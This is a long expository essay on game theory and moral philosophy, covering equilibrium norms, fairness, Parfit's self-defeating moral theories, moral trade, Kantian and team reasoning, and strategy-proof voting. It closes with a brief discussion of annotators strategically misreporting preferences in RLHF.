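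The economist Ken Binmore (2007) argues in *The Origins of Fair Play* that even in modern societies with courts and police, rules must be equilibria to last. Judges and police officers are players too, and they will stop doing their duties in the long run if those duties conflict with their incentives. Kaushik Basu makes the same point about speed limits in *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*. Drivers slow down because they fear the traffic police, who do their job because they fear their superiors, and so on. On this view, enforcement consists of people's expectations about one another.

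Basu extends the argument to leaders. Suppose an army comes under sudden attack and will survive only if every soldier runs to the same one of ten hills. There is no time to discuss which hill, but if the soldiers have already chosen a commander, they can all run where he points. His power depends on each soldier believing that the others will obey him.

### Stability before efficiency and fairness

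Binmore uses "social contract" to mean the common understandings that let a society's members coordinate. According to Karl Widerquist's *Review of "Natural Justice" by Ken Binmore* (2024), Binmore wants a social contract to be stable, efficient and fair, and thinks it cannot succeed without the first two. Binmore complains that most political philosophers ignore stability and efficiency and usually get fairness wrong.

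A stable contract can be inefficient. Binmore illustrates this with the Stag Hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau. Two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together and 2 each if they both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, he gets 0 and the other gets 3. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, but so is hunting hares, because a hunter who switched to the stag alone would get 0 instead of 2.

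Talking may not get them out of the worse equilibrium. Suppose Adam promises Eve that he will hunt the stag. If he means it, persuading her to do the same gets him 4 instead of 0. If he secretly plans to chase hares, persuading her still gets him 3 instead of 2. Eve therefore learns nothing from the promise. Binmore concludes only that people need some reason to trust each other, such as a record of past dealings, not that trust is irrational.

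### The folk theorem

Repetition can provide that reason. The folk theorem, which several game theorists found independently in the early 1950s, is a group of results about games that players repeat with no known end. In its simplest form, sufficiently patient players can sustain, as a Nash equilibrium, any feasible pattern of play that gives everyone more than their minimax payoff on average. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible.

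In the proof, the players agree on a pattern of play and threaten to hold anyone who departs from it to the minimax payoff from then on. In the soldiers' Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is the 1 that each gets from mutual defection. Let δ be the probability that there will be another round. If both always cooperate, each gets 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 3 and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more.

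The same threat can sustain much less attractive arrangements. Suppose one player always cooperates, while the other defects in two rounds out of every five. Their average payoffs are 1.2 and 2.4. The exploited player still does better than the 1 she would get under punishment, so this arrangement is an equilibrium if both players are patient enough, and it is also Pareto efficient.

The theorem also doesn't settle the dispute between the two officials, because repetition adds more equilibria to choose from. If they face their choice every year, they can follow rule A every year, rule B every year, or any rotation between the two. In every case, each official gets at least 1 on average, which is more than the minimax payoff of 2/3. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, calls the number of cooperative equilibria "embarrassingly large".

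Some of these equilibria may be less secure than the theorem suggests. Basu notes that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma breaks down if the players know which round will be the last. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody can reward cooperation in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Players also need to know who has broken the rules, which gets harder as a community grows. Punishing can also leave the punisher worse off, so a threat may not be credible. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* addresses this last problem with a stronger version of the theorem, which requires that players would want to carry out the punishments they threaten.

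The economist Herbert Gintis raised a different objection in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006). He argued that folk-theorem equilibria lack dynamic stability in games with several players, roughly meaning that small disturbances can drive play away from them. He thought evolution had given people emotions that dispose them to cooperate. If Gintis is right, fewer arrangements can last than the theorem implies, but this would not show that the ones that last are fair.

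### Fairness as a way of choosing

Binmore thinks fairness norms evolved to solve this selection problem. He compares them to the French rule of driving on the right, where any solution is better than none. His usual examples are small, such as who goes through a door first or whose turn it is to wash the dishes. People solve these problems so easily that they rarely notice them.

Binmore also thinks all successful fairness norms share a structure, which Rawls captured with the original position. In this thought experiment, people choose rules without knowing which place in society they will occupy. Binmore traces the ability to think this way to food sharing. Two foragers who agree to share their catch do not know who will come home empty-handed, so each has to consider both positions. He suggests that people later applied the same skill to imagining themselves as somebody else.

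Harsanyi thought that people in the original position would maximise a weighted sum of payoffs. Binmore agrees, provided that an outside power enforces their choice. Without an enforcer, he argues, they would choose the efficient outcome at which

(x₁ − s₁)/w₁ = (x₂ − s₂)/w₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the two people's payoffs, s₁ and s₂ are their payoffs under the existing arrangement, and w₁ and w₂ are "social indices" for comparing their gains. A person with a higher index gets a larger gain. Binmore thinks the structure is universal but the indices come from culture, as all languages might share a deep grammar but have different words.

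Binmore cites psychological experiments in which people divided gains in proportion to each person's perceived worth. This is weak support on its own. For any efficient division that benefits both people, some pair of indices makes the equation true, so testing it requires measuring or predicting the indices independently. Binmore does make some predictions, for example that all well-established fairness norms respond in the same way to changes in need, effort and social status.

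He also predicts that, in a fixed setting, the indices will drift until the fair outcome matches the one with the largest Nash product. For Luke and Matthew, that would mean weighting Matthew's index at 14/9 of Luke's, and their neighbours would come to regard 13 evenings out of 14 as Matthew's fair share. Such a norm would help people coordinate, but it could not be an independent check on the balance of power.

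In a comment published with the lecture, the economist Robert Sugden doubted that people need the original position. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, the one who arrived first usually goes first. Sugden follows this rule because he expects other drivers to, and he thinks breaches are unfair because they harm people who relied on it. He does not imagine bargaining with the other driver. He suggests that the rule spread because it is easy to learn and apply. Binmore replied that most norms evolve this way but fairness norms are special, though he accepted that his method was speculative. For the crossroads, at least, Sugden's explanation is simpler and seems sufficient.

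### People who rank moral rules differently

The philosopher Gerald Gaus applies similar reasoning to moral disagreement in *The Order of Public Reason* (2010). He imagines people who rank moral rules differently, each by their own standards, but who often prefer several of the proposed rules to having no shared rule. A rule is eligible only if everyone ranks it above having none. Gaus then sets aside any rule that everyone ranks below some other eligible rule, which usually leaves more than one.

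The table gives an invented example about public records. Each number is a group's payoff if everyone follows the rule, and anyone who departs from it while the others follow it gets zero.

| Rule | Privacy-minded people | Openness-minded people |
|---|---|---|
| A: release records only with consent | 3 | 2 |
| B: release records unless someone objects | 2 | 3 |
| C: release everything | −1 | 4 |
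| D: take every request to court | 1 | 1 |
| No shared rule | 0 | 0 |

Rule C is not eligible, because privacy-minded people would rather have no rule. Everyone prefers A or B to D, so only A and B remain. Yet A, B and D are all equilibria, because a person's payoff falls to zero if they abandon the shared rule while everyone else follows it. If the society already follows A, openness-minded people have a reason to keep following it, even though they would have chosen B.

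Gaus relied on social evolution to pick one of the remaining rules. As an illustration, suppose the two groups are the same size, and a person's payoff from following A or B is the number in the table multiplied by the share of the population that follows the same rule. If a share s follows A, openness-minded people get 2s from A and 3(1 − s) from B, so they switch to A once s passes 60%. Privacy-minded people switch to B once s falls below 40%. A society where 65% of people follow A at the start will therefore end up with everyone following A, and one that starts at 35% will end up with everyone following B. The starting share could depend on an accident, such as which rule the largest town adopted first.

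But if s starts at 50%, nobody switches. Each group keeps its own rule and gets 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would get if everyone adopted the other group's rule. In this model, stronger disagreement makes this deadlock more likely. If each group's second choice were worth 1 instead of 2, the deadlock would cover every starting point between 25% and 75%.

### Skyrms's division game

Brian Skyrms studied how a rule for equal division might evolve without anyone intending it. In his version of the Nash demand game, two players each claim 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 of some good, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than the whole. The table gives one player's share for each pair of claims.

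| Own claim | Other claims 1/3 | Other claims 1/2 | Other claims 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

People meet at random, and each always makes the same claim. Skyrms used the replicator dynamic, a model in which a strategy becomes more common if it earns more than the population average and rarer if it earns less. If L is the share of people who make the low claim and H is the share who make the high claim, then low claimants always get 1/3, middle claimants average (1 − H)/2, and high claimants average 2L/3.

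Suppose 1/6 of the population makes the low claim, 1/3 makes the middle claim and 1/2 makes the high claim. Their average payoffs are 1/3, 1/4 and 1/9, so high claimants become rarer. Low claimants do best at first, but middle claimants do better once high claimants fall below a third of the population. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simulation, everyone in this population ends up making the middle claim of half, as happens in most of the 200 populations with random starting proportions.

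The rest can end up divided evenly between low and high claimants. Both types then average 1/3, while a newcomer who claims half averages only 1/4, because half the people she meets demand too much. Small changes in the mix correct themselves, since high claimants earn less than 1/3 if they exceed half the population and more if they fall below it. The population therefore keeps this mix, even though everyone would get 1/2 if all claimed half. A third of the good goes to waste, because two low claimants leave some of it unclaimed and two high claimants get nothing.

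Equal division does better if people tend to meet others like themselves. Suppose one meeting in five is with someone of the same type and the rest are random. The mix of low and high claimants now balances at 62.5% low and 37.5% high, and both types still get an average share of 1/3. A rare middle claimant averages 0.35, so her type spreads. The encyclopedia reports that with this much sorting, every simulated population converged on equal division.

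These results help explain why equal division is common, but they do not justify it. If people can also see which group others belong to, members of one group can always claim 2/3 when they bargain with members of the other, who always claim 1/3. This rule is efficient because nothing goes to waste, and stable because nobody gains by changing only their own claim. According to *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices*, there is evidence that such discriminatory norms persist.

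### Stable norms that do harm

Punishment can stabilise even worse rules. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found that if enough people are willing to punish, almost any norm can become stable, including a harmful one. In the example about public records, privacy-minded people would ignore rule C if they could, because having no rule is worth 0 to them and C is worth −1. But if others shunned anyone who ignored C, lowering the offender's payoff to −2, privacy-minded people would do better to comply.

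One real case is honour killing, in which families in some places kill children, especially girls, who break norms of sexual morality. According to the encyclopedia, a common explanation is that the killing signals the family's commitment to those norms, which people believe makes its other members more attractive marriage partners. As long as other families judge this way, a family that gives up the practice alone may hurt its members' marriage prospects. Where public order is weak, a group may also use honour killings of outsiders to deter future slights, at the risk of starting a cycle of revenge.

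Efficiency does not rule out such norms either. Basu notes that an outcome can be Pareto efficient even if one group exploits another mercilessly. He also describes how a tyrant can make oppression stable even when every citizen wants him gone. Suppose a million protesters could depose him, and he has room to jail only ten people. If he threatened to arrest ten at random, each protester would face a tiny risk. But if he announces the order in which he will arrest people, the first ten on the list know they will go to jail if they protest, so they stay home. The next ten foresee this and stay home too, and so on down the list until nobody protests.

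Binmore can accept all this because he treats stability as necessary but not sufficient for a good social contract. He says he has no source of moral authority, but thinks nobody else has one either. People who dislike the present contract can join others who share their aspirations and try to change it, as long as they first work out which alternatives are feasible. Binmore (2001), in *Natural Justice and Political Stability*, adds that a leader who ignores fairness risks creating a rival group that uses fairness to organise against him.

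He goes further when he asks what anyone would have gained by urging the abolition of slavery in classical times. This is less convincing, because if a norm depends on what people expect of one another, public criticism can help change those expectations, and it may have to start long before reform is feasible.

Equilibrium analysis can also help reformers choose their methods. Cristina Bicchieri has studied practices, such as footbinding, that can survive because each group wrongly believes the others support them. Asking one group to stop may fail, since its members have reason to hide their doubts. If all the groups declare their real preferences publicly at the same time, they can stop together. This will not work where people sincerely support the norm, so reformers then have to change incentives or the values themselves. Basu recommends guarding against tyrants with a constitution that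 limits the leader's powers before anyone takes office.

Gaus's theory, unlike Binmore's, includes a direct reason to reject honour killing as a moral rule. The girls it threatens would presumably prefer no rule to this one, so it is not eligible, however stable it is. But this conclusion depends on the moral premise that the girls' judgement counts equally with everyone else's, and a family that rejects that premise could still be following an equilibrium strategy.

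## Dominance and the dilemmas it creates for moral agents

People follow an equilibrium rule because of what they expect of one another, but a player with a dominant strategy can choose it whatever the others do. Similarly, a person torn between several values can prefer one option to another without deciding how much each value matters, if that option is at least as good by every value and better by at least one.

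### Dominance across values

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gives the example of Alex, who would love to fly from Boston to Paris for a holiday but worries about climate change. A friend points out that he could fly and pay a fairly small amount to offset twice the flight's carbon. The table ranks his options by each value.

| | Alex's own interests | The climate |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Boston | Worst | Second |
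| Fly without offsetting | Best | Worst |
| Fly and offset double | Second | Best |

Flying with the double offset dominates staying in Boston, so Alex can rule out staying without working out how much carbon a holiday is worth. He still has to choose between flying with the offset and flying without it. Skipping the offset saves him money but is worse for the climate, so neither way of flying dominates the other.

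The result also depends on which values the table includes. Some people believe they have a duty not to cause emissions themselves, and that paying others to emit less does not fulfill it. Staying in Boston is best by that value, so if Alex gives it any weight, no other option dominates staying.

Dominance quickly becomes rare as the number of values grows. Suppose each value ranks two options independently and at random, with no ties. The chance that one option dominates the other is 1/2 with two values, 1/16 with five and 1/512 with ten. If three values rank ten options this way, the chance that the same option comes first on all three is 1 in 100. Real values are not independent. Ord notes that an option's scores under two moral views tend to rise together when the views are aligned and to move in opposite directions when they are opposed. If two values rank every pair of options in opposite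 ways, no option dominates any other. Most arguments about values concern cases closer to this one, because people settle the easy cases without noticing a conflict.

Some arguments from moral risk seem to show that one option is dominant even in a hard case. Suppose someone is unsure whether animals matter morally. If they do, eating meat is a serious wrong, and if they don't, eating meat and eating vegetables are both harmless. She therefore seems to have nothing to lose by giving up meat.

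This works only if the two meals are equally good when animals don't matter, and they may not be. One of Ord's characters, Paul, thinks animals have no moral importance and eats meat mainly because it is a bit more convenient. Giving it up would be only slightly inconvenient, but any disadvantage, however small, is enough to defeat dominance. Excluding convenience and counting only moral considerations doesn't solve the problem. A utilitarian counts the eater's pleasure as a moral good, and someone who thinks it good for happy animals to exist may prefer buying meat from farms that treat animals well to buying none.

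The same gap is more serious in the argument that a woman should avoid abortion in case the foetus has a right to life, because on many moral views the burden of an unwanted pregnancy matters a great deal. In both cases, one could still argue that the possible wrong is much worse than the possible loss from avoiding it. That argument may be good, but it requires weighing the stakes by how likely each view is to be right, which dominance was supposed to make unnecessary.

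### Parfit's parents

Dominance creates a different problem when several agents are involved, because acting on it can leave everyone worse off by their own standards. The two soldiers at the mountain pass ended up worse off because each tried to save himself. Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that the same can happen to people who are doing their duty.

Suppose two parents cannot communicate, and each can either give their own child a benefit worth 2 or give the other's child a benefit worth 3. Each cell lists the total benefit to the first parent's child, then to the second's.

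| | Second parent helps own child | Second parent helps first parent's child |
|---|---|---|
| First parent helps own child | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |
| First parent helps second parent's child | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

If each parent's duty is to do the best they can for their own child, helping their own child is strictly dominant, because it gives that child 2 more whatever the other parent does. But if both parents do this, each child gets 2 instead of 3. More generally, suppose each parent can give either a to their own child or b to the other's. Helping their own child is strictly dominant whenever a is above zero, but if b is larger than a, both children are worse off when both parents do this than when each helps the other's child.

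Parfit changed the case to answer a possible objection, that parents should want to care for their children themselves, not just want them to do well. In the new version, each parent can either gain the means to benefit their own child or enable the other parent to benefit the other child more. Parents who want to be the ones who help still face the dilemma, because if each chooses the first option, both can give their own children less than if each had enabled the other.

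In Parfit's most extreme version, two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children live instead of six. He thought loving parents might be unable to do anything else, and that it is better on the whole for parents to have such love, even when it leads to this outcome.

He admitted that two-person cases are unlikely to occur, but thought versions with many people are common. Poor fishermen who each catch as much as they can to feed their children may deplete the stock and leave all the children hungrier. Lawyers who each put their own clients first, or governments that each put their own citizens first, can likewise leave all those clients or citizens worse off.

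Parfit concluded that common-sense morality, his name for the ordinary view that people have special duties to those close to them, such as their children, friends and clients, can be directly collectively self-defeating. A moral theory is self-defeating in this sense if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person achieves their own moral aims less well than if nobody had. The failure is "direct" because it comes from doing what the theory requires, and not, in the parents' case, from carelessness or weakness of will.

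The pursuit of self-interest is self-defeating in the same way, as the soldiers show, but Parfit did not think this refuted the claim that it is rational for each person to do what is best for himself. That claim is about individuals, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma each person does what is best for himself, given the other's choice. Morality is different, he argued, because it is a "collective code" for how we should all act.

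Parfit proposed two main changes to common-sense morality. When it is self-defeating, everyone should ideally do what would best achieve each person's moral aims. If some people will not cooperate, each person should still do their part as long as enough others do. Suppose that ten parents can each contribute to a project that benefits all their children. Each contribution is worth 2 to every child but costs the contributor's own child 7. If four parents contribute, their children each get 8 − 7 = 1, which is better than if no one contributed. If only three do, their children each get 6 − 7 = −1. The threshold for "enough", which Parfit called k, is therefore four. Above it, a parent could still do better for her own child by not contributing, which would save 7 and lose only 2, but her child would then be a free rider, benefiting at the expense of the contributors' children.

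The revised morality does not guarantee cooperation. The parents should all contribute if each expects the others to, but they may all hold back if each expects the others to hold back. Parfit's revision turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like Binmore's Stag Hunt, where people can still get stuck in the worse outcome.

### Does common-sense morality need revising?

Several critics think ordinary morality already includes what Parfit wanted to add. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, cites Arthur Kuflik's argument that the fishermen already ought to make a joint effort to limit their catch, and that it would be unfair for one of them to fish freely while enough others held back. Parfit accepted this point, and he comes close to it in his own book, where he says that parents who can communicate should promise to help each other's children if the others promise the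 same. Since the promise is the best thing each can do for their own child, common-sense morality already requires it. Parfit's addition would then matter mainly when people can't communicate, and in those cases they may also have little idea whether enough others will cooperate.

Adams also pointed out that Parfit's argument applies only where everyone's children would benefit from the change. Suppose the first parent could give the second's child 5 instead of 3, and the second could give the first's child only 1. If both helped each other's children, the total benefit would rise from 4 to 6, but the first parent's child would drop from 2 to 1. Common-sense morality is not self-defeating here, because the first parent's child does better when both parents follow it. Adams thought the deepest conflicts between loyalty and impartiality look like this. Parfit acknowledged the limit and did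 not claim that his argument supports impartiality in general.

A more basic disagreement is about whether moral duties are aims that people can achieve more or less fully. Adams distinguished between a doctor who acts on the principle of doing the best for her patients and one who tries to ensure that, over her whole career, she does the best for her patients. If neglecting a patient today would earn the money for equipment that would help many others later, only the second doctor has a reason to neglect him. Someone who thinks of duty as the first doctor does may not see it as a failure of her principles if following them leads to results that she herself considers worse. Parfit answered that if it did not matter whether people achieved their moral aims, morality would be a set of pointless rules for testing obedience. This is convincing for the parents, who surely want their children to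 do well, but less so for duties such as honesty, where many people care more about not lying themselves than about how much lying there is.

Adams also questioned the idea that morality must be a collective code. He saw no reason to reject a moral theory because another theory would have better results if everyone followed it perfectly, since nobody ever will. He found it more plausible that a morality should be suitable for teaching and public support. But judging whether it is suitable requires knowing how people actually behave after learning it, which Parfit's matrices do not show.

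Hammerton (2020) also defends Parfit, in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*. The paper considers a theory on which everyone should bring about the best outcome, but what counts as best differs from person to person. For example, my killing someone may be worse relative to me than your killing someone. Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau had objected to this theory with a case in which Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless treated. Each has a drug that would reduce their own killings by one or the other's by two. They will kill two children each if both treat themselves, but only one each if they treat each other. Yet treating oneself is dominant for anyone who aims to kill as few children as possible.

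Hammerton responds by building Parfit's revision into the ranking of outcomes. In cases like this, each person's ranking puts the outcome where everyone cooperates above all the others. This removes the dilemma, but in the parents' case, each parent would have to rank the outcome where their child gets 3 above the one where their child gets 5. Parents might agree that the second outcome is unfair, but it is odd to say that it is worse relative to them because of a duty to their own child. Hammerton argues, with Parfit, that the change is not ad hoc because it corrects the mistake of neglecting what people do together.

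### Moral trade

People who can communicate can also make deals that are possible because their moral views differ, which Ord calls moral trade. His main example is a deal between Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty, and Victoria, a vegetarian who cares most about animals. Paul agrees to give up meat, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have done this for the other's cause alone. Paul thinks a few hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a change of diet, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

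People can trade even if they directly oppose each other on an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Because these donations would largely cancel out, they agree to give both sums to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both support. The trade can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would then regard the two original donations together as equivalent to giving $500 to their own side. Each would therefore prefer sending the $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

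A trade has a default, unlike Alex's choice about the flight, and this default serves as the disagreement point in bargaining. Each party can refuse any option they consider worse than the default. Sometimes no single option is acceptable to both parties, but a lottery is. Suppose two friends can spend an afternoon on separate projects worth 4 to each, or work together on one friend's project, which is worth 10 to that friend and 3 to the other. Each would refuse to join the other's project for certain, but tossing a coin to choose the project has an expected value of 6.5 for each. The friend whose project they choose could instead compensate the other, for example by redirecting some donations. Ord leaves the choice among acceptable deals to bargaining theory.

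Dominance is also a problem for moral trade, because the parties may be tempted to cheat. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each value $1,000 for their own campaign at 3, for the opposing campaign at −3 and for Oxfam at 1. If both give to Oxfam, they get 2 each, and if both fund their campaigns, they get 0 each. If only one gives to Oxfam, that person gets −2 and the other gets 4. Funding one's own campaign is therefore strictly dominant, and the deal is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

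*Factual trust*, in Ord's terms, is confidence that the other party will keep their promise. People can build it by showing receipts, renewing the deal each year or putting money in escrow that they lose if they cheat. *Counterfactual trust* is harder to build, because Victoria also has to believe that Paul would have gone on eating meat without the deal, and even Paul may not know this. Receipts can't show it, and the problem gets worse the longer the deal lasts, because it is harder to say what someone would otherwise have been doing ten years later. Ord suggests short deals between friends who trust each other's honest judgement.

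The default can also shift in ways the parties don't see. The blogger jefftk points out in *Counterfactual Trust* that a donation may help a charity raise all the money it can use, which frees other donors to spend their money elsewhere. If people with very different views support Oxfam as a compromise, some of the freed money could go to causes that Rebecca or Christopher opposes.

People may also change the default deliberately. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat so that others will pay him to stop. Ord replies that if people thought such offers made things worse overall, they would stop making them. This limits the harm, but it could also end many good trades. Even an honest trade is only better by the standards of the parties who make it. It may be worse by everyone else's, though Ord thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people with all kinds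 of views take part.

People have tried a few times to create a market. During the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters in different states who wanted to swap votes. For example, a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state could vote for Al Gore in exchange for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader. Thousands of people could post offers. A federal appeals court later held that honest swaps without payment were legal. Another website planned to cancel out donations to the two main parties in 2012 and send the money to charity, but it closed before it made any trades.

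### Changing the reasoning instead of the payoffs

Ord observes that people with a strict duty to keep promises may find moral trade easier than most consequentialists, who would think it wrong to keep their side of a deal if breaking it did more good and had no other bad effects. One explanation is that promise-keepers have different payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case where one player keeps her promise first and the other can gain 1 by breaking his. If guilt would lower his payoff by more than 1, he keeps it. But then the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is no longer always better for him. Three other proposals keep the payoffs the same and change how the players reason.

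In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier contrasted two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. A constrained maximiser does her part in a fair and efficient outcome if she expects the others to do theirs and if that outcome is better for her than if nobody did. Otherwise she acts like a straightforward maximiser. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she therefore cooperates with other constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else.

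With the soldiers' payoffs, two constrained maximisers get 2 each, while any other pair get 1 each. If players choose their dispositions before they play and can see each other's choices, constrained maximisation is a dominant strategy, because it does better against another constrained maximiser and no worse against a straightforward one.

The argument depends heavily on how well people can read one another. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 80% of the time, and otherwise both defect. They also mistake a straightforward maximiser for one of their own 20% of the time, and get nothing when he defects. On average, constrained maximisers get 1.3 and straightforward maximisers get 1.2. If constrained maximisers make that mistake 30% of the time, the averages become 1.25 and 1.3, so straightforward maximisers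 do better.

Critics also doubt that people can bind themselves in this way. Once the other player has committed to cooperating, a player still does better by defecting, so it is unclear why she should keep a disposition that now leaves her worse off. Gauthier's reasoning applies to a game in which people choose dispositions that others can see, but in the original game they choose actions. According to the encyclopedia, this general approach is the least influential of the main attempts to reconcile morality with self-interest.

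**Kantian equilibrium.** The economist John Roemer proposed that people often ask a different question: what would I want everyone to do? Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, gives a general definition. A set of actions (x₁, …, xₙ) is a Kantian equilibrium if no player would prefer everyone to change their action in the same way. In symbols, for every player i and every permitted change r,

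Vᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ≥ Vᵢ(φ(r, x₁), …, φ(r, xₙ)),

where Vᵢ is the player's payoff and φ(r, x) is the action that results from applying the change r to x. A Nash equilibrium, by contrast, considers only what happens if one player changes alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is a Kantian equilibrium because each player would drop from 2 to 1 if both defected. Mutual defection is not, because both would like everyone to switch.

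Sometimes everyone should randomise. Suppose 20 people can each submit their name for a prize, which is awarded only if exactly one person submits. If all submit or none do, nobody wins. If everyone submits with probability p, each person wins with probability p(1 − p)¹⁹, which is largest at p = 1/20. Somebody then wins about 38% of the time.

The philosopher Jon Elster called this kind of reasoning magical thinking, because people act as if their choice could determine what others do. A player who cooperates on Kantian grounds will cooperate even with someone she knows will defect, and get nothing. Istrate treats the reasoning as something people do rather than defending it as rational, and cites experiments in which people judge an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Douglas Hofstadter gave a different justification, which he called superrationality. He argued that two people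 who are in exactly the same position and reason equally well should reach the same answer, so only the outcomes where they act alike are possible. Players can reason this way without magical thinking only if they are sure that they think alike.

Even players who all reason this way can fail to coordinate. In one of Istrate's games, each player gets 5 if both choose C or both choose E, but if they choose differently, one gets only 1 and the other only 2. Both matching outcomes are Kantian equilibria, so the players can't use the rule to choose between them.

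The rule has a more serious limitation when values conflict. The privacy official would want everyone to choose rule A, and the openness official would want everyone to choose rule B. Neither agreement is a Kantian equilibrium if the permitted changes are for everyone to adopt A or everyone to adopt B, because one official would always prefer the other rule. Istrate suggests that in a similar game both players could follow a fair coin toss, and tries to extend the theory to such procedures. But he doubts that a general version would be practical, and proves that finding a mixed Kantian equilibrium can be computationally intractable even in two-player symmetric games.

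In team reasoning, each player asks what "we" should do, works out which combination of actions is best for the group, and does her part. The economist Michael Bacharach developed this idea partly to explain games where the players' interests coincide. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing High and both choosing Low are Nash equilibria, but team reasoners choose High because it is better for the group. Istrate shows that Kantian equilibria are a special case of the equilibria that team reasoning can produce.

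In the soldiers' Prisoner's Dilemma, a team that wants the highest total payoff will have both players cooperate, for a total of 4. But this depends on the payoffs and the team's goal. In Aumann's version, where a lone defector gets 6 and mutual cooperation gives each player 2, the same team would have one member defect and the other cooperate, for a total of 6. A team that cared more about equality would reject this because the cooperator gets nothing.

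Team reasoning also works only if the players know they are on the same team. A player who reasons as a member of a group while the other player reasons for himself will lose out, just as a Kantian would. If she first checks whether he reasons the same way, she faces Gauthier's problem of reading other people. Critics can also object that replacing each player's payoffs with the group's changes the game, since two players who both want the highest total no longer have a conflict.

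The parents could form a team fairly easily, because both would rather each child get 3 than 2. The two officials would find it harder. They can agree that adopting either rule is better than failure, but they cannot tell which rule is best for "us" until they have a way to combine their rankings of A and B.

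## Voting on values: honest reports, majority cycles and lotteries

Voting is the most familiar way to combine rankings such as the two officials'. It works for any number of people, and most voting rules require only rankings, so nobody has to say how much privacy is worth. Game theory applies because voters choose what to report. Researchers who favour this approach look for voting rules that give people with different values a reason to report honestly and still produce a sensible result when majorities contradict one another.

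### Honest ballots

Three members of a hospital ethics committee have to choose among policies A, B and C.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Their rule compares A with B by majority vote, and then compares the winner with C. If everyone reports honestly, A beats B by two votes to one, and then C, Ana's last choice, beats A by the same margin. If Ana claims to rank B above A, B beats A with her vote and Ben's. B then beats C with the same two votes, and Ana gets her second choice.

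The honest rankings form a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even though each member's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785.

A voting rule is strategy-proof if reporting one's true preferences is a dominant strategy for every voter. Majority voting is strategy-proof when there are only two options. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that if voters may hold any ranking, at least three options can win and the rule always names a single winner, then the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which the first choice of one fixed voter always wins. Under any other rule that meets these conditions, some voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

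Gibbard (1977) then considered rules that use chance. One strategy-proof rule draws two of the three policies at random and holds a majority vote between them. But if all three members rank A first, this rule leaves A out one time in three. Gibbard showed that if a rule must also choose any option that everyone ranks first, only random dictatorships are strategy-proof. A random dictatorship draws one voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and adopts that voter's first choice. Ana has no reason to lie because her ballot matters only if she is drawn, and then the policy she ranked first is adopted.

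The drawback is that a random dictatorship never picks a compromise that nobody ranks first. Suppose each of the three members has a favourite policy worth 1 to that member and nothing to the other two, while another policy, D, is worth 0.9 to each of them. All three would be much better off with D than with the one-in-three chance of their favourite that a random dictatorship gives them.

### Annotators who steer a language model

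AI companies use something close to a vote when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the language model is then trained to give answers that score highly. If annotators disagree about values, the reward model has to combine their views. Annotators who understand how it does this can gain by misreporting their preferences, which is why *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats collecting feedback as a problem of designing incentives.

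*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers. The first cares only about brevity, and the second only about caution. One answer scores 1/2 on both qualities. The other scores 3/4 for brevity and 0 for caution. A method that picks the highest total payoff chooses the balanced answer, by 1 to 3/4. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike caution as much as he likes brevity, his reported payoff from the balanced answer drops to 0. The totals become 1/2 and 3/4, so the brief answer wins. His true payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the second labeller's falls from 1/2 to 0.

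The damage can be much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that for one existing method, a single labeller can reduce the average payoff almost to zero by exaggerating how much he cares about a quality that matters to nobody. They also prove that with k labellers, the worst-case average payoff of any strategy-proof method is at most 1/k of the best possible. Their proof treats training as a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In the committee, for example, a random dictatorship would give members an average of only 1/3 even if policy D were worth almost 1 to each of them.

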